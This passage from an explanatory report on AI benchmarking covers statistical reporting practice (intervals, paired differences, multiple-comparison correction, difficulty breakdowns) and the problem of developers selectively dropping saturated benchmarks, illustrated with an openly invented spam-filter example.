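Designers can reduce the first problem by leaving the models they used to select items out of the ranking, though newer models from the same developers may share those models' weaknesses. For the second problem, people have to check every selected item.

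### Regular renewal

New questions limit the damage from leaks and can be made harder as models improve, but they help rank models only if they are hard enough. LiveBench renews its questions regularly, and its top models were still too close to separate.

It also makes scores from different dates hard to compare. An evaluator can link two versions by testing several models on both, as Cognition did, or by keeping some items in both. The test then needs ongoing maintenance. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) presented the benchmark's first version in June, less than five months before version 2.0.

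Like Truong and colleagues, Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping test items secret and publishing the methods. They also recommend publishing the item writers' credentials and the results of checks for leaks. NIST has begun a voluntary testing programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, in which models process secret, or "blind", data that developers are not meant to train on (Defense One, 2026). The first tasks involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

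### Rules for reporting

In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced voluntary draft guidance on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that the draft recommends giving confidence intervals or standard errors and limiting claims to what the benchmark covers. The international network's document does not cover interpreting results or testing AI agents, although many of the hardest benchmarks now test agents.

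**Evaluators should state which accuracy an interval describes.** NIST's *New Report* (February 2026) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, performance on the benchmark's exact questions, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on the wider population of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for the choice of questions. In NIST's analysis of 22 language models, some pairs may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is appropriate when the questions themselves matter, as in a fixed regression test, but claiming that one model is better at science requires generalized accuracy.

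**Comparisons of two models should report the paired difference with its interval.** *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents software that turns item-by-item results into a sentence with the difference between two models, its 95 percent interval, a paired significance test and the number of items. Wang points out that the paired error depends on which two models are compared, so a leaderboard that prints one error bar per model can't fully replace this. Publishing every model's result on every item lets readers compare any pair.

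**Significance tests should correct for the number of comparisons.** A ranking of nine models implies 36 pairwise comparisons. Chandrahas reanalysed such a ranking on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not significant after correction. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) fits one statistical model to all the scores at once, which also accounts for questions being grouped by subject.

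It helps to **break results down by difficulty**, judging how hard each question is by how models outside the comparison perform on it. Grouping questions by the compared models' own failures brings back the selection problem. The question writers' difficulty labels are also a poor basis. On GPQA Diamond, NIST found only a weak relationship between these labels and how hard the questions were for language models.

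**Benchmark reports should include consistency as well as accuracy.** In NIST's analysis, models averaged about 83 percent on two tasks, one about simple tables and one about logic, but they answered individual table questions more consistently than logic questions. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) likewise urges attention to the reliability of AI agents.

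**Put native and transfer scores side by side, with each transfer set's easiness.** Readers also need the score for guessing and the class balance.

**Papers should describe their scoring software and settings.** Liao and colleagues cite a finding that different settings for BLEU, the translation measure, can change a score by up to 1.8 points. The gap between the top two systems on one translation leaderboard was 0.14.

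**It is better not to average easy and hard sets.** Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives results on an older and a newer version of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The last column is the average of the two, which Cognition doesn't report.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-2 | 92.8% | 27.3% | 60.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 91.4% | 55.8% | 73.6% |
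| GPT-6 Astra | 89.9% | 57.9% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8% | 37.3% | 63.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3% | 21.5% | 54.9% |

SWE-2 has the highest score on the older version but trails GPT-6 Astra by 31 points on the newer one. Averaging the two scores reduces that gap to 14 points. If a report averaged eleven tests like the older version with one like the newer, SWE-2 would rank above GPT-6 Astra.

### A misleading results paragraph, corrected

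All the figures in this example are invented. Two spam filters, one new and one old, were trained on a dataset of messages called North. South and East are two other such datasets. Each test set has 1,000 messages, half of them spam.

The misleading version:

> The new filter sets a record, averaging 90.6 percent accuracy on North and South, compared with 89.7 percent for the old filter. It scores 84.0 percent on North and 97.1 percent on South, a dataset it had never seen. This shows that it generalizes extremely well.

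The corrected version:

> The new filter leads the old one by 1.2 points on North's own test set, but this difference and the one on South could both be due to chance. On East, the new filter is 3.5 points worse, a significant difference even after correction for three comparisons. On the 300 North messages that were hardest for other filters, the new filter scores 61 percent and the old one 60 (95 percent interval for the difference: −3.9 to 5.9 points). Both filters score higher on South than on North, but so do four filters trained on other datasets, so South is probably easier. These results give no evidence that the new filter generalizes better. Each filter had only one training run.

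| Test set | Easiness (average of four outside filters) | New filter | Old filter | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North (native) | 80% | 84.0% | 82.8% | +1.2 (−0.8 to 3.2) |
| South | 95% | 97.1% | 96.5% | +0.6 (−0.3 to 1.5) |
| East | 73% | 71.0% | 74.5% | −3.5 (−5.9 to −1.1) |

Every number in the misleading version is correct, but it leaves out East, averages an easy set with a harder one, and treats South's easiness as a strength of the filter. The intervals are calculated from the messages that only one filter classified correctly. On East, the new filter alone classified 60 messages correctly and the old one alone 95, a difference of 35 with a standard error of about 12.

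### When developers drop a benchmark

When developers stop reporting a saturated benchmark, readers no longer see score differences that are mostly noise, but they also lose a way to compare new models with older and smaller ones.

In August 2026, Agarwal and Jain compared Indian models with four leading ones. Sarvam-105B scores 90.6 percent on MMLU and 98.6 percent on MATH-500, but they found no reported scores for the four leaders on either test. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, the best of the four scores 91.6 percent and Sarvam-105B scores 81.7. On Humanity's Last Exam, with tools allowed, the scores are 64.7 percent and 11.2. A reader who saw only the older tests might think that Sarvam-105B had nearly caught up.

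A missing score is also ambiguous because, as Agarwal and Jain note, a developer may never have run the test, or may have run it and kept the result private. This lets developers choose flattering results. If a new model is exactly as good as its predecessor and its developer runs 20 independent benchmarks, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one will show a statistically significant improvement. If the developer reports that one and drops others as "saturated", readers can't tell luck from progress. Esposito and Zhang point out that whoever runs a benchmark can similarly shape results by choosing when to retire saturated or unfavourable items.

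OpenAI did better when it dropped SWE-bench Verified, because it published its audit and explained its reasons. A developer could go further by naming its benchmarks before testing a model and giving a reason for each one it later removes. It could also move saturated tests to an appendix and keep running them, which would preserve the comparison over time and might reveal a regression. A test like MATH-500, with 500 short problems, would take little extra compute.
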